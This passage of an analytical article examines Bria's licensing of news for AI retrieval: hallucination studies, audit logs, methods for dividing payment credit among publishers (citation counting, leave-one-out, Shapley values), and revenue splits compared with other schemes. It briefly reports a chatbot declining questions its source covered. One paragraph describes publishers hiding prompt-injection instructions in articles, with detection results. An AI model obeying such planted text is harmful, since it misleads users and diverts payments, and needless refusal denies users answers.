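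On the 31 questions that the official site covered, the GPT-4 chatbot using that site produced no hallucinations, while the one using Google produced two, or 6%. On the other 31 questions, the Google version produced six, or 19%. Chatbots without any retrieval hallucinated in about 40% of their answers. These results are encouraging for trusted sources, but the numbers are small and the tests took place in 2024, on GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The official-site chatbot also avoided hallucinations partly by declining to answer. It answered only 22 of the 62 questions, correctly declining the 31 that its source didn't cover but also declining nine that it did.

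A larger Icelandic study used newer models and a subject closer to journalism. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a system based on Google's Gemini models on 287 questions prepared ahead of Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening talks to join the European Union. The system answered each question twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

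The reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually because they considered it untrustworthy. They objected to a source in only 6% of the answers from the curated collection, but the two figures can't be compared fairly because for those answers they could object only that an article was out of date. The web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time, and the curated answers 48.5%. Much of that gap must come from the age of the curated articles, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013.

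Among the answers that addressed the question, the reviewers rated 89% of the curated ones and 85% of the web ones as factually accurate, a difference small enough to be chance. But they considered 87% of the curated answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers. Choosing the sources carefully seems to have produced answers that an institution would be more willing to publish, but that weren't measurably more accurate.

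The Icelandic team also gave the model a list of trusted websites to prefer, but this raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Bria's closed collection has an advantage here because it keeps out unapproved sources entirely, unless the customer also lets its assistant search the web.

A closed collection may not contain the answer, and for news this is likely to be the main difficulty. Suzgun and colleagues sorted the chatbots' 1,497 mistakes by cause. In 71.5%, the system had found nothing useful or had found a source with different details, while in 3.3% it had the right source and misread it. A model has more chances to make mistakes in a longer answer. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 results from the AI company Vectara, in which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5–19.2% when they summarised a document they had been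 given. An answer therefore still needs to be checked against the article, which is possible only if the system has retrieved the right one.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in the February test and still answered 90% of the questions correctly, because other outlets carried the same facts. If one publisher's national story is unavailable, a customer can often get it from another. The retrieval failures, by contrast, clustered around very local details and little-known people and places. Small papers can supply these facts and few other outlets have them, so the study supports Bria's case for including small papers and shows why it needs a great many of them.

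Bria's checking might also help when a question contains a false detail. When the researchers added one in the study, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the chatbot. A loan officer who misremembers the news might ask why Cleveland rejected a conversion that it had actually approved, and a model might invent reasons. If the collection includes a report of the vote, a competent checker should find that the reasons have no support and send the answer to review.

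### The case for keeping a record

Bria promotes the product for its auditability at least as much as for its accuracy. In the News/Media Alliance announcement, Horesh said that every AI output should be "traceable and defensible". A bank can benefit from traceability even if the scores are imperfect. If the business weekly published a correction saying that the lender had not foreclosed on the tower, a bank with a log of sources could find each answer that relied on the story and warn the people who had received it.

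Lawyers have an even more urgent reason to want one. Hobbs and Hinson cite Damien Charlotin's public database, which by November 2026 listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content. In September the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a rule that a person should verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Citations to real, dated articles would make that work quicker, but a Pass from Bria Exchange would not satisfy the rule because it is not a check by a person.

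To find out why a bad answer passed the check, an auditor needs a log that shows each claim, the passage that supposedly supported it and the checker's verdict. Genstrata's system keeps those records. Bria lists more general log fields, but it tells publishers that it tracks their contribution claim by claim, so it may hold the details and could make them available to customers.

A bank may have to keep its records for years, while a publisher that leaves the programme may want Bria to delete its articles. Better logging would not solve this conflict. Bria says it makes a stable record of which sources influenced each output. That record could survive a deletion and would still identify the weekly as a source, but the auditor would also need the article's text as it stood on the day the loan officer asked.

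## How is each publisher's contribution to an answer measured?

Bria divides the publishers' half of the revenue by attribution share, its own estimate of each publisher's share of the credit. Under the terms on the News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing Program* page, "Bria's attribution technology" makes this estimate. The terms don't include a formula, and Bria hasn't published one for text, though it has explained much more about how it credits pictures.

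### How Bria credits pictures

Bria's image generators learn from licensed pictures, each with an identifier that links it to its owner. Bria turns them all into vectors, the same kind of number lists that RAG uses to match passages to questions, and stores the vectors in a database. According to Bria's *Attribution Technology*, Bria also breaks each picture down into concepts, which cover its composition, style, objects, texture, background and foreground. A photograph of a fishing boat at dusk might have separate entries for the boat, the framing and the sky.

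When a customer generates a new picture, the software searches the database for training pictures that resemble it in any of these respects. One photographer's work might match the boat and another's the sky. The software weights each match and records the weights in an attribution vector. Bria calls this vector irreversible, meaning nobody could use it to reconstruct the source pictures. It also says the calculation adds less than 50 milliseconds, which is believable for a search through stored numbers.

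A picture earns money only if its score exceeds a relevance threshold, and Bria caps the number of pictures that can share in one output. Common subjects have many matches, which is why the software credited far more pictures for "ocean sun" than for "blue rose" in Adato's demonstration. Each owner gets less when more pictures share in an output.

Bria's claim to photographers that a growing catalogue doesn't dilute their earnings is only partly true. Someone who photographs sunsets loses nothing when the catalogue gains pictures of tractors, but new sunset pictures that clear the threshold reduce their earnings because more owners then share the money from each sunset a customer generates.

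Bria's patent, *Attributing generated visual content to training examples* (Adato, Achituv and colleagues, 2024), follows the same order. It describes software that determines the properties of a generated picture, compares them with those of the training pictures, attributes the generated picture to a subgroup of the training pictures, and updates a record for the source. The abstract doesn't mention removing a training picture to see whether the output changes.

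### Why resemblance doesn't prove influence

Suppose an image generator produces a lighthouse that looks very much like one photographer's picture. If the generator learned from thousands of lighthouse pictures, it might have produced almost the same image without that photographer's work. Training a second model without the picture and comparing the results would test this, but doing so for millions of pictures would take too much computing.

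Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found a way to remove a picture's influence from an image generator completely without retraining it. They built 24 generators out of many small models, each trained on a different selection of the data, and switched off every small model trained on that picture. The generators used between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. For each generated image, they measured the largest change from removing any one unit of the training data. A unit was a single picture in most of the generators, all the pictures of one person in six, and all the work of one artist in two.

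The largest change shrank as the number of images used to train a generator grew. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. They also used a slower method, training 1,282 separate models on small sets of handwritten digits, and found the same pattern.

The researchers also tested attribution by resemblance. They matched each generated image to the most similar training image, removed that image's unit from the data, and generated the image again. If the new image still matched the removed unit, the match couldn't have been evidence of influence. These false attributions became more common as the training sets grew.

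An image from a generator trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and it changed significantly when the researchers removed all of Campin's work. An image from a generator trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but it stayed largely the same when they removed all of Jones's work.

Paul Melcher, a consultant to the picture industry, wrote in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that once a generator has learned from tens of thousands of pictures, the one that most resembles its output is "almost never the actual cause". Commercial models are trained on far more images, up to about a billion.

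The error rates don't transfer directly to Bria. Dai and Gifford credited a single best match, whereas Bria splits credit among up to several hundred pictures and compares them concept by concept. They also stress that they removed only one picture, person or artist at a time, and that images may still be attributable to larger groups. Getty's whole collection could matter a great deal to Bria's model even if no single Getty photographer does. But Bria presents its weights as measures of influence, and comparing pictures can't establish influence.

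Other companies have been looking for methods that can measure each source's contribution. *TokenTrace at CVPR 2026* (Collomosse, 2026) describes how Adobe's researchers began in 2023 by matching pictures on visual similarity, then moved to hiding watermarks in the training data and looking for traces of them in the output. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) at Sony gave each source its own removable component, so that they could generate exactly the picture the model would have made without it. The method works only for models built this way from the start.

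Bria's picture weights are best understood as a rule for sharing money by resemblance. Photographers may well consider that fair, and it is better for them than receiving nothing.

### What changes when the system retrieves text

RAG makes the removal test practical. The system can identify the passages it fetched, so it can delete one from the prompt and rerun the model in seconds, without retraining.

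The list of passages still doesn't show what the model used, since the answer may have come from its training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. If a model misstates a figure from an article about office rents, the article contributed to the statement but doesn't corroborate it. If the model produces the right figure from its training, an article containing that figure corroborates the statement even though it didn't contribute to it.

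If Bria Exchange looks for evidence only after the customer's model has drafted an answer, a contributive measure would give every publisher a score of zero, and only a corroborative measure could be used to divide the money.

In its overview for Alliance members, Bria says publishers earn more the more their journalism is "relied on to make AI outputs defensible", which sounds corroborative. But on its page for text suppliers, Bria says it identifies the works that "meaningfully shaped an output", which is a contributive claim.

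### What exactly does Bria count?

Public descriptions of the deal disagree about what is measured. Digiday reported both that payment depends on how often Bria's customers use a publisher's content and that Bria determines how much of the content went into a given output. The News/Media Alliance wrote of the "degree" of use. In its overview, Bria promises tracking "at the claim level", but also says that compensation depends "entirely" on how often AI systems cite a publisher. Its page for text suppliers lists meaning, structure, style and factual contribution.

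Payments can differ greatly depending on which of these quantities Bria counts. Suppose that in one month Bria Exchange fetches a business weekly's articles for 100 answers and a daily paper's for 50. Forty answers cite the weekly for one claim each, and thirty cite the daily for three claims each. The weekly gets 67% of the two papers' combined credit if Bria counts fetches, 57% if it counts the answers that cite each paper, and 31% if it counts supported claims.

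Style would be a strange thing to measure in this setting. If a bank's assistant takes a vacancy rate from an article and reports it in its own flat prose, the answer keeps none of the reporter's style. Bria's page also covers training and fine-tuning, where style matters more, and the mention of style may have been written with those in mind. A columnist or magazine would still want to know whether style counts towards payments under this licence.

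A smaller conflict concerns minor contributions. The Alliance said Bria's software credits every piece of licensed content used to create an output, but for pictures, Bria applies a threshold and a cap. If it does the same for text, an article that supplied one minor detail might get nothing.

The choice of measure can affect an industry for years. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that platforms valued news only by the traffic they sent to publishers, and that this narrow framing cost publishers enormously.

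### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose the bank's assistant answers another question about offices in Cleveland, this time with four claims drawn from three articles by different publishers:

- Only article A, from the business weekly, reports that a lender has foreclosed on a tower (claim 1).
- Articles A and B, the second from a daily paper, both report that vacancies rose (claim 2) and that the city approved a conversion into flats (claim 3).
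- Only article C, from a property newsletter, reports that a landlord is looking for a buyer (claim 4).

The simplest method is citation counting. Each time an article supports a claim, it gets one citation:

citation share of i = citations of article i ÷ all citations

A has three citations, B has two and C has one, so their shares are 50%, 33% and 17%.

Leave-one-out measures how much value disappears when the system removes an article. If U is the value of the answer that a given set of articles can support, and N is the full set, then

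leave-one-out credit of i = U(N) − U(N without i)

If U is the number of supported claims, removing A lowers U by one, because no other source supports claim 1. Removing B leaves U unchanged, because A also supports claims 2 and 3. Removing C lowers U by one, because no other source supports claim 4. A and C therefore get one unit of credit each, and B gets none. The credits add up to two, but the answer has four claims, so Bria would have to scale the credits up to shares of 50%, 0% and 50% before dividing any money.

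The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the articles arrive one at a time and each gets credit for what it adds to those already there. Since the result depends on the order, the method averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [U(P and i) − U(P)]

Here n is the number of articles, the sum covers all n! orders, and P is the set of articles that arrive before i. Three articles can arrive in six orders. In three of them, A arrives before B and adds three claims. In the other three, B has already added claims 2 and 3, so A adds only claim 1. A therefore adds two claims on average. B adds two claims when it arrives before A and none when it arrives after, for an average of one. C always adds one. The shares are 50% for A and 25% each for B and C.

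| Article | Claims it supports | Citation counting | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (business weekly) | 1, 2, 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B (daily paper) | 2, 3 | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| C (property newsletter) | 4 | 17% | 50% | 25% |

Bria's choice of method wouldn't change the weekly's credit for this answer, but it would determine whether the daily gets a third of the credit or none.

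Economists like the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets all four of these conditions. The credits add up to the full value of the answer. Two articles that add the same amount to every combination get the same credit, and an article that never adds anything gets none. An article's credit for two answers combined is the sum of its credits for each, which is convenient for monthly payments.

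Leave-one-out fails the first condition, and the case of B shows why that matters. Removing either A or B leaves claims 2 and 3 intact, but removing both destroys them. Dai makes the leave-one-out argument in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), saying that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it. This is a sound test of whether one picture was necessary, but as a payment rule it would let a company use a thousand similar photographs and owe nothing to any of their owners. Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of redundancy causes attribution decay. According to MIT, it is not yet known whether the decay also affects language models, but news archives are full of repetition.

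In simple cases like this one, Shapley shares can be calculated without averaging, by giving each claim one unit of credit and splitting it equally among the articles that support it. A gets 1 + ½ + ½, B gets ½ + ½, and C gets 1. Bria's "claim-level attribution" could mean exactly this, which would be a sensible choice. It could also mean counting citations claim by claim, which would make C's share a third smaller than under the equal split.

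How the software splits an answer into claims affects payments as well as coverage scores. If it counted the landlord's search for a buyer as two claims, one about the building and one about the sale, C's Shapley share would rise from 25% to 40%.

### What the experiments found

Counting citations takes little work because the model usually writes them itself, but that also makes them weak evidence of a publisher's contribution. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites earlier research that found AI search engines' citations highly unreliable and easy to manipulate. In Zhang and colleagues' clinical-guideline tests, genuine quotations often supported a claim only partly. Even full support doesn't prove that the model used the source.

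Cohen-Wang and colleagues directly tested which parts of the source material a model uses. Their method, ContextCite, removes random selections of sentences from the material given to a model and calculates how likely the model would then be to write its original answer. It does this several dozen times and fits a simple equation that gives each sentence a weight. Sentences whose removal makes the answer much less likely get high weights. The method doesn't need to generate and compare new answers, since it calculates the probability of the original one.

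They tried it on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One collection was about Wikipedia articles, one required combining several documents, and the third required summarizing CNN and Daily Mail stories. To judge a method, they removed the sentences it ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

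ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out and semantic similarity, with only 32 rounds of removal. In one example the material contained 98 sentences, so leave-one-out would have needed 98 rounds. Semantic similarity performed poorly, which is relevant to Bria because that method is the closest textual equivalent of the one Bria uses for pictures. But each news test used a single article, so the results show which sentences mattered and can't be used to divide credit between newspapers.

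ContextCite would also be awkward for Bria to use. It needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which many commercial models don't reveal, and Bria promises to work with any model a customer chooses. Cohen-Wang and two colleagues note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) that ContextCite has to fit a new equation for every answer. They propose an approach that needs less computation and is based on attention, the internal weights a model gives to different parts of its input. In the earlier tests, a simple version of this approach worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi-3.

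Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley with payments in mind. It needs only the question, the sources and the finished answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The rest is arithmetic. A set of sources is worth

U(S) = Σ wⱼ × (the highest support score for point j among the sources in S)

where wⱼ is the weight of point j. The method then calculates the Shapley value of each source. If A supports a point with a score of 1.0 and B supports it with 0.6, they split the first 0.6 equally and A keeps the remaining 0.4, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. An article with fuller evidence earns more than one that mentions the fact in passing.

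The researchers tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three public collections, with six possible sources for each question. Two people listed the sources they judged relevant. The researchers scored each method by dividing the number of sources on both its list and theirs by the number on either list, so a perfect match would score 1. On one collection, MuSiQUE, MaxShapley scored 0.88 while processing 5.4% as much text as the full Shapley calculation. KernelSHAP, the strongest of the other shortcuts, needed to process about 15 times as much text as MaxShapley to do as well. MaxShapley also scored higher than leave-one-out on all three collections. Every Shapley method did worse on MS MARCO, a collection with messier and sometimes confusing sources.

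These results are good evidence of who deserves credit, but weaker evidence of how much they deserve. People labeled each source only as relevant or irrelevant, so the labels can't show whether B deserves 33% or 25%. The researchers also compared MaxShapley's ranking of the sources with the full Shapley ranking and found strong agreement on two collections and moderate agreement on the third.

One drawback of the full calculation is that the model must write a new answer for every combination of sources, and another model must grade each one. The grades can also be unreliable. Patel and colleagues found that two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0, and a publisher's payment shouldn't depend on such differences in wording. MaxShapley avoids regrading whole answers, but it still relies on a model to judge the support each source provides.

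### The cost of measuring properly

With ten articles, leave-one-out requires ten extra runs of the model. A full Shapley calculation requires an answer for every possible combination of articles, which means 1,024 (2¹⁰) answers for ten articles and more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a compromise of about ten runs per article, or 100 for ten articles. MaxShapley can score the support with one request per article.

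*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes leave-one-out as a reasonable choice for companies on a tight budget, though less accurate and robust than the Shapley value. That paper used the scores to select material for a model to read. Leave-one-out also undercounts duplicated articles, which is a much bigger drawback for payments because duplicates are very common in news.

Bria has less need for speed than these researchers did, because although the bank needs its answer immediately, the weekly can wait until the end of the month for its share. Bria could run a method that needs little computation on every answer and one that needs more on a random sample, to check whether the first method consistently overstated some publishers' contributions.

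### Many papers, one story

Suppose a fourth publisher, D, rewrites article A an hour after it appears and keeps all three of its facts. The system now fetches both versions.

Under citation counting, A and D get a third of the credit each, while B falls to 22% and C to 11%. C loses a third of its share even though nobody copied it. Under leave-one-out, C gets all the credit because it is the only article whose facts appear nowhere else. The weekly that discovered the foreclosure gets nothing once someone else rewrites its story. The Shapley value gives A and D 29% each, B 17% and C 25%.

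The Shapley result is the most sensible of the three, since it pays the newsletter for its exclusive and still pays for the shared facts. But it pays the rewriter as much as the reporter, because all three methods measure what an article contains, regardless of how the publisher got it.

Bria could use the publication dates it already supplies with its citations to give a larger share to the first article to report a fact. But newspapers would then have a reason to rush, and the earliest article in Bria's collection might itself be a rewrite of a report from a paper that never signed up and so would earn nothing under any formula.

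A second report can also be valuable. If the daily's reporter checked the vacancy figures independently, the bank has more reason to rely on them. The basic Shapley calculation treats claim 2 as fully supported by A alone, so B's confirmation adds no value to the answer, and A and B divide the same credit. Patel and colleagues suggest extending their method to reward sources that corroborate each other. For news, the software would first have to distinguish independent reporting from a rewrite, which can be hard even for an editor.

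Bria divides credit only after the search has selected the passages. If the search returns ten passages and includes D's rewrite instead of A's original, A gets no credit, however carefully Bria divides it. A publisher that rewrites another's article under a headline similar to the questions bankers ask could gain more from the search than from the attribution formula.

A measure that counts claims rewards publishers for having facts that people ask about and few others have published. This is narrower than rewarding quality, though Bria's overview says that "quality determines your return". Counting claims often favours a local paper with no competitors. It does much less for an expensive investigation, because a fact that took a reporter six months to establish counts as one claim, the same as a fact taken from a press release. MaxShapley can give some points more weight than others, but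 the researchers weighted every point equally in their tests to avoid relying on yet another model's judgment.

### Writing to be cited

Any formula that pays publishers for citations gives them a reason to tailor their articles to increase their payments. A company could easily do this by publishing the same story twice. If A and D belonged to the same company, rewriting its own article would increase its share from 50% to 67% under citation counting and to 58% under the Shapley value. Bria could prevent this by treating all of a company's articles as one source for each claim, which would return the share to 50% under both methods. To do so, Bria would need to know which titles have the same owner, even if they sign separate contracts.

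Another tactic is to add background facts to every article, so that a short report about one building also states the city's vacancy rate, average rent and population. The article could then support more claims, and on a slow day it would take almost no effort to write. This tactic is difficult to forbid because readers might find some of the added facts useful.

The order of the sources can also affect the result. In a small test on 30 questions, MaxShapley's score was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the researchers shuffled them. In their main tests, the researchers shuffled the sources before each request so that no source would benefit from its position, and Bria could easily do the same.

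A dishonest publisher could go further and hide instructions in an article, telling the model to ignore everything else and repeat a particular statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this attack, called prompt injection. When it worked, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The ranking was correct because the injected text had caused the answer, but a payment system based on influence would have sent most of the money to the attacker. Bria can also use the same scores to detect the attack. Members of the programme sign contracts under their own names, so they have much more to lose from cheating than an anonymous website.

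### Who could check the measure?

Bria says its text attribution is reproducible, and that in its picture system identical outputs always produce identical attribution. If so, an auditor could easily rerun the software on the same answer and articles and check that it produced the same shares. That would catch bookkeeping errors but not a bad formula, which would also produce the same shares each time.

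Publishers can't easily check their share of the credit themselves. Suppose Bria tells the weekly that it earned 2% of the month's credit. Even if the weekly could count every citation of its own articles, it couldn't confirm the percentage without the totals for every other publisher. Bria has promised each publisher reports only on that publisher's own stories.

Customers may not see the shares either. A customer running a Bria model on its own computers submits each output to Bria's attribution service, which handles images and video but not text. According to Bria's documentation, the service confirms that it has accepted a picture, calculates the attribution afterwards, and doesn't return the result. For text, an auditor could at least start from the exportable logs that Bria promises customers.

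An industry auditor could review the measure of each publisher's contribution. The Alliance for Audited Media, best known for verifying newspaper circulation, has certified a standard that the marketing company Partnerize uses to credit publishers for their influence on purchases, according to TechIntelPro's *Partnerize Unveils VantagePoint for Publishers*. Partnerize's product differs from Bria's, but the certification shows that publishers and a technology company can agree on an outside body to review an attribution measure.

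University researchers could also do the audit. Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley so that a third party could use it without access to the inner workings of the model that wrote the answer. With a sample of questions, retrieved articles and answers, an auditor could calculate the shares itself and compare them with Bria's. It could also remove articles from some of the prompts and see whether those with high shares made the most difference to the answers. This second test would be unfair if Bria is measuring support rather than influence, so Bria would first have to say which it means to measure.

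Confidentiality is the main obstacle, because a bank won't want outsiders to read its employees' questions. Sending vectors instead of the text might not solve this. An earlier version of Bria's documentation for its picture service describes the vectors that customers send as "irreversible", but *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) shows that text can be reconstructed from its vector alone. A list of attribution weights alone would reveal much less, but an auditor couldn't recalculate anything from it.

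The auditor could avoid the problem by opening a test account and asking its own questions. It could choose stories whose history it knows, such as a foreclosure that one paper broke and five others rewrote, and see how Bria divided the credit. It could then ask Bria to withhold the original and check whether the shares changed as they should. No bank would have to disclose anything for these tests. The auditor would still need the real logs to confirm that Bria had applied the same formula to paying customers' answers and added up the month's shares correctly.

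## How much could a publisher earn, and how do other schemes pay?

A publisher's income from the Bria licence depends on two numbers, Bria's revenue from licensed content and the publisher's attribution share:

payment = ½ × revenue from licensed content × attribution share

Bria hasn't published any revenue figures for Bria Exchange, so this example uses an invented one. If customers paid Bria $1 million in a year, the revenue pool would be $500,000, and a publisher with 0.5% of the credit would earn $2,500.

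A 0.5% share is the average when 200 publishers take part. If all of the Alliance's roughly 2,200 members joined and earned equal credit, each would get about $227. Bria would need $20 million in revenue for the publisher with a 0.5% share to earn $50,000, perhaps enough to pay a junior reporter.

A publisher that joins early may increase what existing members earn, because Bria needs a large collection to attract customers and the newcomer may add more to revenue than it takes out of the pool. Once the collection is good enough to sell, though, another daily that covers the same national stories will mostly take credit from existing members.

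### From the customer's bill to the publisher's payment

The News/Media Alliance describes the payment as "50% of all revenues for use of their content". "All revenues" suggests Bria divides the money before subtracting its costs, which would be good for publishers, but contracts often define revenue more narrowly than summaries do. If Bria could first deduct $300,000 for computing, the pool in the example would fall to $350,000 and the publisher's payment to $1,750.

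The phrase "for use of their content" is also ambiguous. A bank that buys Bria Exchange gets scores, decisions and logs as well as articles. If Bria charges one price for everything, the full price might count as revenue from content, or Bria might assign part of it to the software and keep that part. The Alliance's summary doesn't specify which.

Resellers take their cut before Bria does. Suppose a software firm builds Bria's system into a research assistant, and its customers pay $1 million for the part that uses licensed articles. If the firm keeps 40% and passes $600,000 to Bria, the publishers' pool is $300,000, and the publisher with a 0.5% share gets $1,500. Publishers as a group then receive their contractual half of Bria's revenue, but only 30% of what customers spent. They could protect themselves by setting a minimum wholesale price or by calculating their half from the reseller's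 sales. Neither Bria nor the Alliance has announced such a term.

The reseller may not price the articles separately. It might charge $100 a month for an assistant that also drafts letters and searches the customer's own files, and the amount that reaches Bria would then depend on how well Bria negotiated. Bria has a strong incentive to negotiate hard, because it loses a dollar for every dollar the publishers lose.

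Bria has told Alliance members that legal, financial and scientific content will follow news, and those suppliers could also share the pool. If they earned 60% of the credit, the news publisher's share would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%, worth $1,000 from the original $500,000 pool, or $600 after the reseller's cut. The publisher would be no worse off if the new material made total revenue two and a half times as large, which is possible because a law firm may want news only as a supplement to case law. Bria could instead run a separate pool for each kind of text, but it would then have to decide how to divide the price of an answer that used more than one kind.

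A similar problem arises when customers pay different prices. Suppose a bank pays Bria $600,000 for one million answers, while the developer of a cheap consumer app pays $400,000 for 40 million. A banking magazine earns 1% of the credit in the bank's answers and none in the app's. If Bria divides each customer's money separately, the magazine gets $3,000. If Bria pools the money and gives every answer equal weight, the magazine has 10,000 answers' worth of credit out of 41 million and gets about $122. Streaming services have long argued with musicians over the same choice. Specialist publishers, whose readers tend to work for companies with money, have reason to ask Bria which method it uses before they sign.

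### Payment by use, with no published minimum

On its product page, Bria offers pay-per-use pricing, with no upfront licensing fee and no subscription. This makes the product easy to try, since a bank can connect its assistant, run a few thousand questions and stop. However many customers sign up, publishers earn nothing until those customers' staff ask questions that need the news.

Bria hasn't published a price per answer. At one cent each, it would take 100 million answers to bring in $1 million. A company whose 10,000 employees each asked ten questions a day, 250 days a year, would generate 25 million answers, so four such customers would bring in $1 million a year. Bria might well charge more to banks and law firms, for which a wrong answer is expensive.

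One story earns very little at that price. If companies' assistants cited an Ohio weekly's foreclosure report 40 times in a month, and the weekly got half the credit each time, its payment would be

40 × $0.01 × ½ × ½ = $0.10

At a dollar an answer, it would be $10. A publisher therefore needs many citations across its whole output to earn a significant amount, and a scoop doesn't raise its earnings much unless Bria charges more for it.

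Competition will limit what Bria can charge. AI data brokers crawl the web and sell what they collect. Pachal notes that one of them, Exa, charges $1 per 1,000 pages of full text. At that rate, Bria would have to deliver a billion pages to earn $1 million. Bria can ask for more because it has the publishers' permission and supplies evidence that a compliance officer can use. But customers that don't value those things can buy similar facts more cheaply from the brokers, which Jonathan Roberts of the magazine publisher People Inc. says "take content from the internet for free".

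Neither Bria nor the Alliance has published a minimum payment. Guaranteeing even $1,000 a year to each of 200 publishers would cost Bria $200,000 before it made a sale, so a company of its size would understandably prefer to share revenue. Publishers therefore carry part of the risk of a new product, but because the licence is non-exclusive, this is mostly limited to the work of joining and any liabilities they accept.

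### Is half too much for Bria to keep?

wpfolio's *The Licensing Deal That Exposes the Creator Gap*, a newsletter for people who run WordPress sites, objects that the deal normalises a structure in which somebody else captures half the value of a publisher's content. Publishers that control their own sites, it argues, can deal with AI companies directly and keep 100%. The newsletter's operator sells WordPress plugins and has an interest in that conclusion, but plenty of publishers would share the complaint. They remember how much of their advertising money went to middlemen.

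Most small publishers have no direct offer to compare with Bria's. Matt Prohaska, a consultant who has worked on nine media co-operatives and collectives, told Digiday that publishers find it hard to get deals from the biggest technology companies. He said anything that pools opportunities and attracts those companies' attention "is a win".

Even where a buyer exists, selling to it costs money. Suppose a bank would pay the Ohio weekly $4,000 a year for access to its archive, and the weekly would spend $3,000 on a lawyer and staff time to arrange the contract. It would clear $1,000 in the first year. If the same $4,000 reached Bria as revenue from the weekly's articles, the weekly would get $2,000. But renewing the direct contract in the second year might cost only $500, leaving the weekly with $3,500, compared with $2,000 through Bria. An intermediary is therefore most useful for small or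 one-off sales, and a publisher with a steady corporate customer would do better to sell to it directly, which the licence allows.

For its half, Bria has to find customers, run the search, check the answers and calculate everybody's share. Whether this is worth 50% depends on costs that Bria hasn't disclosed. Other intermediaries keep anything from a fifth of revenue to all of it. Perplexity promised participating publishers 80% of the revenue from its Comet Plus subscription when it announced the service, and set aside an initial $42.5 million to pay early partners, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025).

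These percentages are hard to compare because each applies to a different amount. Perplexity's applied to what subscribers paid for one product. Bria's applies to what Bria receives, which may be a small part of what a customer pays for an AI assistant. If a software firm earned $10 million from its assistant and spent $500,000 of that on Bria Exchange, publishers would get half of the $500,000, or $250,000. That is 2.5% of the assistant's revenue, so a 10% share of that revenue would bring them four times as much.

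I find the objection more persuasive as a worry about custom than as a reason for a small paper to stay out.

Brookings warned in June 2026 that intermediaries' cuts would be hard to change once the industry saw them as normal. Bria gave picture owners half in 2023, ProRata offered news publishers half in 2025, and the Alliance has now presented the same split to its members twice. If half becomes the norm, a later intermediary may offer no more than that, even if it could afford to pay 70%.

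### How the alternatives work

Prebid, an organisation best known for open-source advertising software, published a guide to AI payments in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, summarises the guide's four models: a charge for each page a crawler fetches, a charge for each permitted use, a share of an AI product's revenue, and a directly negotiated contract. Bria combines the second and third, charging its customers by use and giving its publishers a share of the revenue.

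| Scheme | Who sets the price | Who measures use | What publishers have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bria | Bria sets customers' prices; the contract fixes publishers' half | Bria | Not public |
| ProRata | Advertisers' spending determines revenue; the contract fixes publishers' half | ProRata | Apparently nothing by September 2026 |
| Google's pilot | Google | Google | From under $1,000 to over $1 million a year |
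| Internet Licensing Collective | The Collective and each AI company | The Collective applies its own rules to reported use | Yahoo's fee is not public |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Each publisher, from $0.001 a page | Cloudflare, with the publisher's own logs as a check | Not public |
| Factiva | Dow Jones, in its contracts with publishers | Dow Jones | Royalties, amounts not public |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Publishers propose terms and buyers decide | Microsoft | Not public |
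| Reach's deal with Amazon | The two companies | Presumably Amazon | Not public |
| News Corp's deal with Meta | The two companies | Not public | Up to $50 million a year agreed |

Only the crawling charge lets a publisher independently check the count, because each fetch appears in its own website's logs. But a crawler can store the page and use it in any number of answers after paying once. At Cloudflare's minimum price, a million fetches would bring in $1,000, less a commission that Cloudflare doesn't publish. The industry has been moving towards payment by use, and Pachal reports that Cloudflare switched in July 2026, with the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners.

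### ProRata's half

ProRata's licence is the closest precedent, because the Alliance offered it to members a year before Bria's, with the same split. ProRata (2025) promised them that content owners "always receive a 50% share of revenues". ProRata also measures the use of sources in a similar way. Its founder, Bill Gross, told Caltech Alumni that a language model can break an answer into claims and then look for those claims in the sources, and he compared the resulting payment to a royalty.

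Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of 99 AI licensing deals, said in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money. Kelly doesn't work for ProRata and could be mistaken. But according to Digiday, all of ProRata's revenue in 2025 came from advertising. Half of a new search engine's advertising revenue is unlikely to be much when the search engine has to compete with Google for readers.

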